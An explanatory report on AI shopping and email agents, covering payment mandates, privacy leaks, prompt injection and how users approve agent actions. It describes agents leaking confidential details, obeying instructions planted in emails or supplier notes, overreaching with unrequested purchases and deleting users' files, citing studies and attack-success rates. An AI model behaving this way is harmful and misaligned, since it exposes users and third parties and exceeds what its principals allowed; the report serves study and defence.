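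Whether the user is present also affects whether he sees the terms of sale. A man who confirms a flight himself has a chance to notice that it is non-refundable. If he is away when the agent books it, the airline's signed checkout may include the refund policy, but he hasn't read it. Goodwin advises merchants to make sure that the user sees the terms before the agent buys, rather than leaving them in a part of the checkout that the agent never shows anyone.

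### Three protocols for three questions

AP2 is one of three payment protocols that companies announced within a month of each other in autumn 2025. The three mainly serve different purposes, and one purchase could in principle use all of them, though people often describe them as rivals.

| Protocol | Announced | Main question | In the flight purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | 14 October 2025 | Is the agent genuine? | The airline checks which agent is visiting its site |
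| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | 29 September 2025 | How is checkout done? | The agent books through the airline's checkout from inside the chat |
| AP2 (Google) | 16 September 2025 | What did the buyer authorise? | The airline and the wallet check the flight against signed conditions |

Under Visa's protocol, an agent signs the requests it sends to a shop's website, so the shop can tell a known shopping agent from a bot pretending to be one. This would address Amazon's complaint that Meta's Muse doesn't identify itself. Signing doesn't prevent a genuine agent from making mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight.

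*Protocol Deep Dive*, an analysis written when AP2 was at version 0.1, reports that the Agentic Commerce Protocol connects an assistant directly to a merchant's checkout and passes the payment through Stripe, a payments company. OpenAI launched the protocol alongside Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers and Shopify merchants inside ChatGPT. Walmart and PayPal joined the following month, according to FStech's *Banks, bots and buying*.

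AP2's specification has changed the most. More than 60 firms supported the protocol at launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version had separate mandates for the buyer's intent, the cart and the payment, and the AP2 roadmap limited it to card payments by buyers who were present. Version 0.2 introduced the open and closed mandates and covers buyers who are away. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, where two working groups are developing it. The specification still doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

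Companies support these protocols, but few people seem to use them. Agents placed only a tiny share of Black Friday orders, and purchases made in the buyer's absence were probably rarer still, especially since OpenAI's dots ask for approval each time. Mastercard's *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world* reports that only one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. In a survey that Visa commissioned in May, 61% of Americans trusted generative AI to handle payments if Visa secured the transaction, compared with 23% otherwise. Visa has an interest in the higher figure, and people may not act as they say they would in a survey.

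### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the agent finds two flights. One costs $480 and leaves at 10:30 p.m. The other is a daytime flight that costs $495, and its airline pays the agent's developer for each booking. A third airline has a daytime flight for $430, but the agent never searches that airline's flights.

| Flight | Mandate with only a price limit | Mandate that lists daytime flights | Buyer confirms at checkout |
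|---|---|---|---|
| $480, overnight | Goes through | Airline refuses it | Goes through if he misses the departure time |
| $495, daytime, sponsored | Goes through | Goes through if listed | Goes through if he accepts it |

If the only condition is a price limit, the $480 flight passes every check even though he ruled it out. The agent left out his "not overnight" condition before anyone signed anything. He could have noticed it was missing when he approved the conditions on the screen, but the signature shows only that he approved the conditions listed there. Blackburn and colleagues make the same general point, that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose.

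Sometimes the agent and the buyer understand a word differently. For example, people would disagree about whether a flight that leaves Los Angeles at 4 p.m. and lands in New York shortly after midnight is "overnight." Listing the exact flights settles the question if the buyer checks the times.

The $495 flight is a harder problem because it met his request for a daytime flight under $500. Yet he paid $65 more than he needed to, perhaps because someone was paying the agent's developer without his knowledge. Even a perfect record of his instructions would make the purchase look proper. A mandate has no standard place to record which flights the agent left out or who was paying its developer. The e-book experiment suggests that asking him to confirm at checkout wouldn't help much either, since most shoppers there chose a sponsored book and few noticed any steering.

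AP2's designers are fairly open about this limit. They assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text on a page for an instruction. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker and try to limit the damage from a bad choice. In the flight purchase, a hijacked agent could waste up to $500 at a permitted seller, which is far better than giving the agent the card number.

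Under AP2, the buyer can sign the open mandates with his own digital credential, or the company that provides the agent can sign them after getting his approval. If the company signs, the airline has to trust that it really asked him. One company may run the agent, the trusted surface and the wallet, so if he later disputes the purchase, much of the evidence may come from the company whose agent he is complaining about.

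*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England staff blog, raises the question of how payment law, which has deterministic requirements, can work with AI systems that may respond differently to the same input. AP2 partly addresses this by requiring that ordinary code run every check, so the same mandate always gets the same result. The language model still drafts the conditions and picks the flight, and the $480 and $495 purchases went wrong at those steps.

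### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks warned that agents could increase the risk of scams, fraud and privacy breaches. The banks were Bank of America and Capital One (United States), NatWest (Britain), ING (Netherlands), Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and ASB (New Zealand). "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests," they wrote, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They also said customers were enthusiastic about shopping with agents, and the technology was moving faster than standards and consumer protections.

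The banks want an auditable record of each purchase, covering what the customer asked for, what authority he gave, and what happened before and after the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). AP2's mandates and receipts would supply much of this, but not the original request in the man's words. Keeping the request too would make it immediately clear that "not overnight" had been left out, but it would mean storing more of people's conversations.

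They also want agents to identify themselves in transactions and companies to disclose more about how agents make decisions. Of these proposals, only that disclosure could reveal why the agent chose the $495 flight.

Two of the risks the banks describe concern the payment itself. Agents may ask for a customer's card details and type them straight into websites, or steer the customer towards payment methods with weaker protections. The banks have a commercial reason to worry about the second risk, since some of those methods may bypass their cards. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout on a $300 purchase. It also reports that JPMorgan Chase, which wasn't one of the six, has begun blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers hand over.

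No payment or AI company seems to have replied to the six banks directly, but some were already selling products that addressed part of the banks' concerns. Five days before the banks' warning, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard had released products for managing the risks of agents. Both were also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to verify an agent's identity. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) noted that the banks were calling for standards while payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology.

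## What can go wrong when an agent reads, writes and forwards messages?

An agent with access to someone's messages can misinform her, make promises in her name, or pass on what other people told her in confidence. In a test built from difficult cases, the best agent disclosed something it shouldn't have in about a third of tasks, and the worst in more than nine tenths. An agent can also mistake a stranger's text for its user's instructions, though developers have made this much rarer.

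### One email, four tasks

Suppose the woman with the savings account is helping to organise her mother's seventieth birthday. Her sister emails to say that she has started cancer treatment, can't come unless the clinic moves Friday's session, and hasn't told the rest of the family.

The woman's agent might summarise the email as "your sister can't come". That would mislead her, because the visit depends on the clinic. Her sister may then lose her place at the table. The woman could check the email, but people ask for summaries to avoid reading the originals.

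If the agent drafts a reply, the woman can correct it before anyone else sees it. But she may not, and the reply may mislead her sister about how the woman feels, as can happen when people send AI-written messages themselves.

Once the agent sends the reply itself, its mistakes reach someone else. If it promises that the woman will drive her sister to the clinic every week, the sister may cancel other arrangements before the woman finds out. It might also send the reply to the wrong address, or mention something private from the woman's calendar.

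Finally, the agent might forward the email to the cousin who is booking the restaurant. He only needs to know whether to keep a seat, but he also learns the diagnosis. The email is accurate and goes to the correct address, but forwarding it violates the privacy of the sister, who has never used the agent and may not know it exists.

### The sister's permission

The woman may have told her agent to let everyone know who is coming, and her email provider may have issued a token that permits sending. Neither permission amounts to her sister's consent, because the sister shared the information with one person for one purpose.

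An agent doesn't need written consent every time it mentions somebody. The sister presumably expects the organisers to hear that she might not come. People rely on such expectations constantly and rarely state them. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy on them, called contextual integrity. Under this theory, passing on information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the context in which someone first shared it.

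*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the condition under which sharing is allowed. The condition on the sister's email is confidentiality. Forwarding it changes the sender and recipient and breaks that condition, though the information stays the same. A rule that sorted information only into secret and not secret would have to allow both emails or neither.

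Whether an agent should share information depends on the context as well as the recipient. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes cases where someone is entitled to information in one context but not in another. If the cousin were a nurse at the sister's clinic, he might be entitled to read her file at work, but he still shouldn't receive her diagnosis in an email about a restaurant.

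### How often agents pass on too much

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent came across a background check and included it. No task included a request for protected information, and the agents could complete every task without disclosing any.

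To decide what counted as protected, the researchers had an AI model judge whether the agent should share each item, first as someone strict about privacy, then as someone moderate, and then as someone fairly unconcerned. They kept only the items that the model judged the agent shouldn't share in all three roles, then checked them against privacy laws and regulations. The leaks should therefore be fairly clear-cut, and human reviewers largely agreed with the model's judgements.

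| Model and the software running it | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

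The agents completed nearly all their work, so a user who only checked that the update had gone out would notice nothing wrong. *Capable but Careless* (2026) found the same problem in another stress test, where agents about equally good at their tasks differed by more than 80 percentage points in how often they leaked information.

The five-run column suggests that leaks depend heavily on the task. If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had a 32.5% chance of leaking on every run of every task, it would have leaked at least once in five runs on about 86% of tasks. It did so on only 46%, so it probably leaks repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on many others.

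These results don't show how often agents leak information in everyday use. Guo and colleagues wrote the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. They then kept only the tasks in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked something. Because that model is OpenAI's, this selection may also make the comparison between companies unfair, perhaps to OpenAI's disadvantage.

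Leak rates varied widely by type of information. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they were supposed to protect and 29.4% of American social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They were better at protecting information that looks sensitive in any context, including medical conditions, than information that is sensitive only when shared with certain people. An agent may therefore be more likely to reveal that the sister has booked a hotel room for one than to reveal her diagnosis.

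*Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents disclose more after seeing other agents disclose things, which could make leaks more likely in a group conversation where several people's agents reply.

The woman can reduce the risk by telling her agent to write the cousin a new message ("please keep one seat open") instead of forwarding her sister's message. But an agent can also add things when it writes a new message, as the recruiter's agent did with the background check.

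### Mistaking a stranger for the principal

Anyone who knows a user's email address can attempt a prompt injection by sending an email that the user's agent will read. The agent may mistake text in the email for an instruction because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Database programmers solved a similar problem by keeping commands separate from data, but nobody has found an equally clean separation for language models.

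Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent only to summarize her inbox. If one email contains a planted instruction and the agent obeys it, the agent can forward her private messages to the attacker. The attacker doesn't have to know her and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Anthropic regards any agent that can both read private data and take action as exposed to this kind of attack.

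Developers measure how often such attacks succeed. The table gives results from Anthropic's own documents, which VentureBeat reported for February 2026 and The Decoder for the later Claude Opus models.

| Test | Attack success |
|---|---|
| February 2026 model controlling a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| The same, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| The same, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
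| Claude Opus 4.8, general test by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, the same general test | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The fall from 57.1% to zero exaggerates the progress because the tests differ, but the drop from 5.5% to 2.0% is a like-for-like comparison. The February results also show why a rate means little without the number of attempts, since even zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. If an attack worked on 2% of inboxes, an email to a thousand of them would compromise 20. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

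Newer models have mostly improved further. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the document. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves. This matters for email because a cautious person might well paste a suspicious message into a chat to ask whether it is genuine.

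Companies train models to ignore planted instructions and use other software to detect them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft also isolates untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. These methods make attacks less likely to succeed, but the software can still miss planted instructions and the model can still follow them.

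Another approach is to limit what a fooled agent can do. Microsoft's FIDES system controls where information may flow. With this kind of control, ordinary software might refuse to send anything from the woman's inbox to an address that first appeared in a stranger's email, even if the model tried to send it. But this would also stop her from honouring a genuine request to use a new address. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes another defence, AirGapAgent, which gives an agent only the data its task requires. A token with a narrow scope can also limit an agent's powers, by letting it read email but not send any.

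### Arguments that contain no instruction

Text from a stranger may affect an agent even if it contains no instructions. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persuasive conversation changes how an agent carries out a later, unrelated task.

The agent first gave its position on a controversial subject such as climate geoengineering. It then read an argument for the opposite position, stated whether it agreed, and moved on to a coding problem or web research, for example on how to help a friend quit smoking. In a second condition, the agent had an equally long conversation about a neutral subject. In a third, it went straight to the task.

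| Before the web research | Average time | Average number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation | 61 seconds | 2.1 |
| Persuasive conversation | 96 seconds | 2.4 |
| No conversation | 83 seconds | 2.5 |

After persuasion, the agent spent 56% longer on the research and visited 16.3% more sites than after the neutral conversation. On the coding problems, it finished in about half the time but made larger revisions. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the persuaded agent behaved more like the agent that had no conversation, which suggests that the neutral conversation changed the agent's behavior more than persuasion did.

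Jeong and colleagues also thought that agents which are easier to persuade might change their behaviour more. They measured susceptibility by how often a change of position lasted through eight unrelated exchanges, and found no reliable link with the size of the later change in behaviour. Agents behaved much the same whether or not they had adopted the new position. The measure is noisy, though. Even without any persuasion technique, the main model changed its position and kept the new one about half the time.

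That model was gpt-4.1-nano, which is small and old. It was told to visit at least five websites but visited about two, so a current agent may react very differently. The experiment also didn't involve email, and longer browsing isn't necessarily worse research. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on opinion tests alone. An agent that reads a campaign's newsletter might keep its stated views but do its next task differently, or the reverse.

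### What recipients make of AI-written messages

*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which recipients found messages less trustworthy when they believed AI had written them. Recipients also lost trust in senders who disclosed using AI, because they took it as a sign of low effort and insincerity. People who use AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships.

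This reaction is at least partly reasonable. If someone spent an hour writing an apology, the recipient can infer that the quarrel mattered to the sender. She can infer much less from an apology that took ten seconds, even if the words are identical. An email rescheduling a dentist's appointment carries no such signal, so little is lost if an agent writes it.

Some experiments directly measure how readers' impressions of an author change when they learn that AI wrote the text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers gave their impressions of a fictitious author, learned that AI had written the text, and answered the same questions again. The text stayed the same, so any change must have come from the disclosure or from being asked twice. Asking twice is a weakness, because repeating a question suggests that the answer should change. A fictitious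 author is also a poor substitute for someone the reader knows, such as a sister, whose messages the reader might judge more kindly or much more harshly.

Senders have an obvious reason not to disclose their use of AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites research by Draxler and colleagues in which writers felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to be rare.

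### When to tell the recipient

Readers and writers want AI use disclosed in some texts but not all. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), they weighed how formal the writing was, how much the AI had contributed, and whether readers would act on the text. One participant thought disclosure was unnecessary after using the AI only "as a reference".

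A sensible test for disclosing an agent's role is whether knowing about it would change what the recipient does. If the woman decides what to say, reads the draft and stands behind it, her sister can rely on it as she would on a letter typed by a secretary. But if the agent sent the offer of weekly lifts without the woman reading it, her sister needs to know before she cancels anything. She would learn far more from "My agent sent this and I haven't read it" than from "written with AI", which could equally mean that software had corrected the spelling.

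Condolences and apologies are harder, because recipients most want to know whether an agent helped write them, and disclosing that it did does the most damage. The woman therefore has a good reason to write these messages herself, but if the agent does help, the potential damage is a poor reason to hide its part.

The law may require disclosure in some of these cases. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers people who interact directly with an AI system, not just the system's customers. It arguably applies when an agent corresponds with someone by itself, but it's much less clear that it applies when a person reviews and sends the agent's draft.

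Labels on outgoing messages also wouldn't have told the sister about the agent before she wrote, when she most needed to know. An agent that only reads and summarises never sends her anything, so no label would tell her it is there. If the woman had mentioned the agent, her sister might have telephoned about the cancer instead of writing.

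## Does asking the user to approve each action work?

Asking the user to approve each action works only when the requests are few and each one makes clear what will happen. When there are dozens, many people click "allow" without reading. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command. Asking before every payment still makes sense, because an agent usually makes few payments and they can be hard to reverse.

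### Four forms of approval

Suppose the woman with the savings account asks her agent to find a better rate and move $6,000. The agent may take 30 steps, such as opening pages, reading her balance, filling in a form and sending the money. She could approve them in four main ways.

| Form | What she sees | When she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | A description of the next step, with buttons to allow or deny it | Before every step |
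| Whole plan | A list of the steps the agent intends to take | Once, before it starts |
| Standing rules | Kinds of action, such as "spend money", to set to allow, ask or never | In advance, and again whenever the rule is "ask" |
| Risky actions only | The few steps that a filter or an AI model has flagged | Only when something looks risky |

Many products combine these forms. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 14 had a way to write rules, and 16 had a way to set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open. Users still have little real choice, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), because commercial agents tend to offer either constant approval requests or an AI check that users can't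 always control.

Asking only about risky actions is difficult because people disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), reviewers judged 125 agent actions and reached an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Deleting an old timesheet, for example, may seem like tidying up to one person when another needs it for a tax return. An assistant that uses the same setting for everyone will therefore ask some people too often and others not often enough.

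### Approval fatigue

To illustrate approval fatigue, suppose an agent asks for 100 approvals in a day, and one of the actions is bad. The user has grown tired of the prompts and examines only 10% of them, though she spots 90% of the bad actions she examines. The chance that she stops this one is 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%.

Better judgement would hardly help her. Even if she never misjudged a prompt she read, her chance of stopping the bad action would rise only from 9% to 10%. Fewer prompts could help a lot. Suppose a filter passes on just ten of the 100 requests, she reads all ten, and the filter includes the bad action 80% of the time. Her chance of stopping it is then 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. But reading every prompt would not help if the prompts are obscure. If she reads all 100 but can recognise only 9% of bad actions from the wording, her chance is again 9%.

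Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of real people. A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

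That decline fits approval fatigue, but the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early on, so long sessions weren't the only reason they missed them. They weren't using their own computers or projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless from the start.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the model had let through, and counting those six as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make automatic review the default.

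In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't necessarily mean that they have tired of checking them, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and nobody tested whether they would notice a dangerous step hidden in one.

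### What goes wrong when agents handle files

Reports of real accidents contain both problems from the illustration: prompts that nobody reads and prompts that nobody can understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an agent wiping a whole drive. The rest described attacks that someone had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

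Failures in the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both. Mistakes by the model contributed in 168 reports and weaknesses in the surrounding software in 218, so the user was often the last of several safeguards to fail.

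Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. People who switch off the prompts aren't necessarily reckless, since Zhong and colleagues write that leaving them on can mean hundreds of prompts in a session.

Uninformative approval prompts show a command but not its effect. In one example, a user asked an agent to replace a word in a file, and the prompt displayed several lines of code to approve. The code only changed "hello" to "replaced", which the prompt could have shown in one sentence. Short commands can be just as unclear. "Run setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run.

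These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people post about the agent that erased their documents but rarely about the times they pressed "deny" and nothing went wrong. The reports show what a better system would need to fix, and Zhong and colleagues built one that moves most of the review to the end of the task. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or discards them. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as an attempt to read a password file, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

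On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 further tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. Holding changes for review works well for files. An email can also wait as a draft, but it can't be held back once it has reached the recipient.

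### How experienced users decide

People don't give every prompt equal attention, although the illustration assumed they do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

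These are self-reports, and the testers' results suggest that they may be flattering. About 77% of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra powers more carefully, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, their chance of catching a bad action is much higher than 9% when it looks dangerous, but may be lower than 9% when it looks routine.

Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to let an agent read than to give it other kinds of access, and 69% were less willing to let it delete files. They also cared whether a request fitted the task and whether they could undo the result. One interviewee's agent asked to delete the computer's C drive. He said that when an agent proposes a deletion, he asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it himself.

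About 62% of the practitioners would never give an agent sensitive data, and 59% would never give it email or other personal information. Consumer agents need such access to manage an inbox or a bank account. The practitioners were mostly thinking of programming agents, which seldom need to read email, so they might still give a personal assistant that access. But their answers suggest that people who know agents well want to limit which information agents can see as well as which actions they can take.

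Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as evidence of what a user prefers. Someone who has pressed "allow" 40 times may trust the agent, or may be rushing to meet a deadline. Software that learns from those clicks could set a permanent rule based on what someone did out of habit while tired.

### Letting users write the rules

Standing rules should avoid this problem because people write them before they are tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the agent's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

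One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Form of approval | Participants | Overreach blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent |
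|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model review first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They blocked about 14 points less than the model-review group, but that difference is less certain.

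The rules themselves caused little of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and only 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule. In the private information category, every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any appropriate ones. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

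It is harder to explain why people with their own rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked about each action. Part of the gap is due to selection, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see those prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. But selection can't explain why more overreaching actions got through in total, since "never" rules only add to the number blocked. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that any action they are still asked about is reasonable, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons.

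Approving overreach also isn't always a mistake. Yan counted any action outside the task as overreach, including a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which at least 84% of each group approved when asked. A traveller may be happy with that call. But the groups still differed on the other six actions. People with their own rules approved 61% of the requests they saw, while people asked to approve each action approved 32%. In 24 of the 56 cases where participants had said beforehand that an agent should never take a certain kind of action on its own initiative, they approved it anyway minutes later.

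Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much protection she has. The study simulated a day, with no real money or messages, and its four broad categories may have made "ask" the only sensible choice. For example, a user who wants her agent to pay for the ride but not the lounge can't express that with a single rule about spending.

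### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A user who reads every prompt can still miss a problem that no single prompt reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks harmless. Only someone who knows what went into the file can tell that sending it breaks the original instruction.

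In the study, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests like this, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
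| Also the original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's instruction and stated the combined effect in plain words: the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment that came from the full invoice rows. The screen didn't label this a violation, so the user still had to compare the effect with her instruction. She could also open the records behind the statement.

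Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing the exact action, file and recipient lowered unsafe approvals by about 12 percentage points, and adding the original instruction and the log lowered them by another 11 points. Arranging the same facts around the consequence lowered them by a further 8 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The arrangement made no difference when the problem depended on several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests when they had the log and the facts were arranged around the consequence. Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in real use than the one in two in this test, so people may stop looking for them.

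A consequence screen needs a reliable account of what the agent has done. Hossain and colleagues took theirs from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own description. In a test without human reviewers, their monitoring software correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations. A user who trusts the screen could easily approve one of the other 13. The software can also block actions without asking anyone. With one small model as the agent, blocking cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100.

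### Fewer confirmations, or one for every payment?

The better screens take time, which is a reason to ask less often. At 33 seconds each, 100 decisions a day would take 55 minutes, which few people would tolerate, while ten would take less than six minutes. If a company improves its prompts without reducing their number, people may just ignore the extra text.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that constantly approving actions also wears users down. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own task, and long use of automated systems can weaken the skills that supervision requires. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments and help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing.

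Their argument also suggests a risk in asking for very few confirmations. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. A user who hears from her agent once a week may have forgotten what she asked for. This is a good reason to restate the original request on the screen, as Hossain and colleagues did, and not to leave all confirmation until the end. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming once when the agent had finished.

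The case for asking every time is strongest for payments. Most people's agents would make only a few a week, among hundreds of other steps, so approving them needn't become a habit. The prompt can show the amount and the payee on one line. The user may also know something the agent doesn't, for example that she is about to pay off a credit card. Wang and colleagues point out that a better model can't solve this problem, because the user hasn't given it the information.

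Yan's results offer some support for asking each time. When people approved each action, about two thirds refused the $12 travel insurance and the $25 lounge pass, neither of which they had asked for. When they relied on their own rules and were then asked about these purchases, only 39% refused each one. Nobody has shown that individual approval would work as well after a year of real shopping. Someone whose agent buys a bus ticket twice a day could soon start approving tickets without looking, and a narrow rule, such as one allowing bus fares up to $5, would serve that person better.

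Messages are harder because there are so many of them. Yan suggests that after the user approves several messages to the same person, the system could propose a rule for that person and ask her to confirm it. Her confirmation would partly answer the worry that she approved the earlier messages only out of fatigue. But the rule can't depend on the recipient alone. In the birthday example, such a rule would cover the cousin booking the restaurant, who still shouldn't receive the sister's diagnosis. A more useful rule would let the agent send "running ten minutes late" without asking, but have it ask before it writes to someone new, makes a promise or passes on what another person wrote.

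For actions that are easy to reverse, such as moving a calendar entry, the agent could reasonably go ahead after a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Doing the same for a $6,000 transfer would be reckless.

### Which approvals count as consent?

Approval counts as consent only if the user understands what she is agreeing to, can refuse, and agrees to something specific that she can still cancel. These conditions are most likely to be met, though not guaranteed, when a confirmation appears just before the action and shows the real amount, recipient and effect. If she presses "allow" without reading her sixtieth prompt of the day, the record of her click, or even a signed mandate, is poor evidence that she agreed to anything in particular.

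A refusal can also be ambiguous. A user who doesn't let an agent open her password file may mean that it shouldn't open that file, or that it shouldn't obtain her passwords by any means. Salerno and colleagues want software to distinguish the two, because a "deny" button usually covers only the first.

Approving a plan can be valid consent to the steps it lists. "Move $6,000 to this account today" is specific enough, while "improve my savings" leaves the agent to decide nearly everything. If the rate, the amount or the bank changes after the user approves, the agent needs to ask again.

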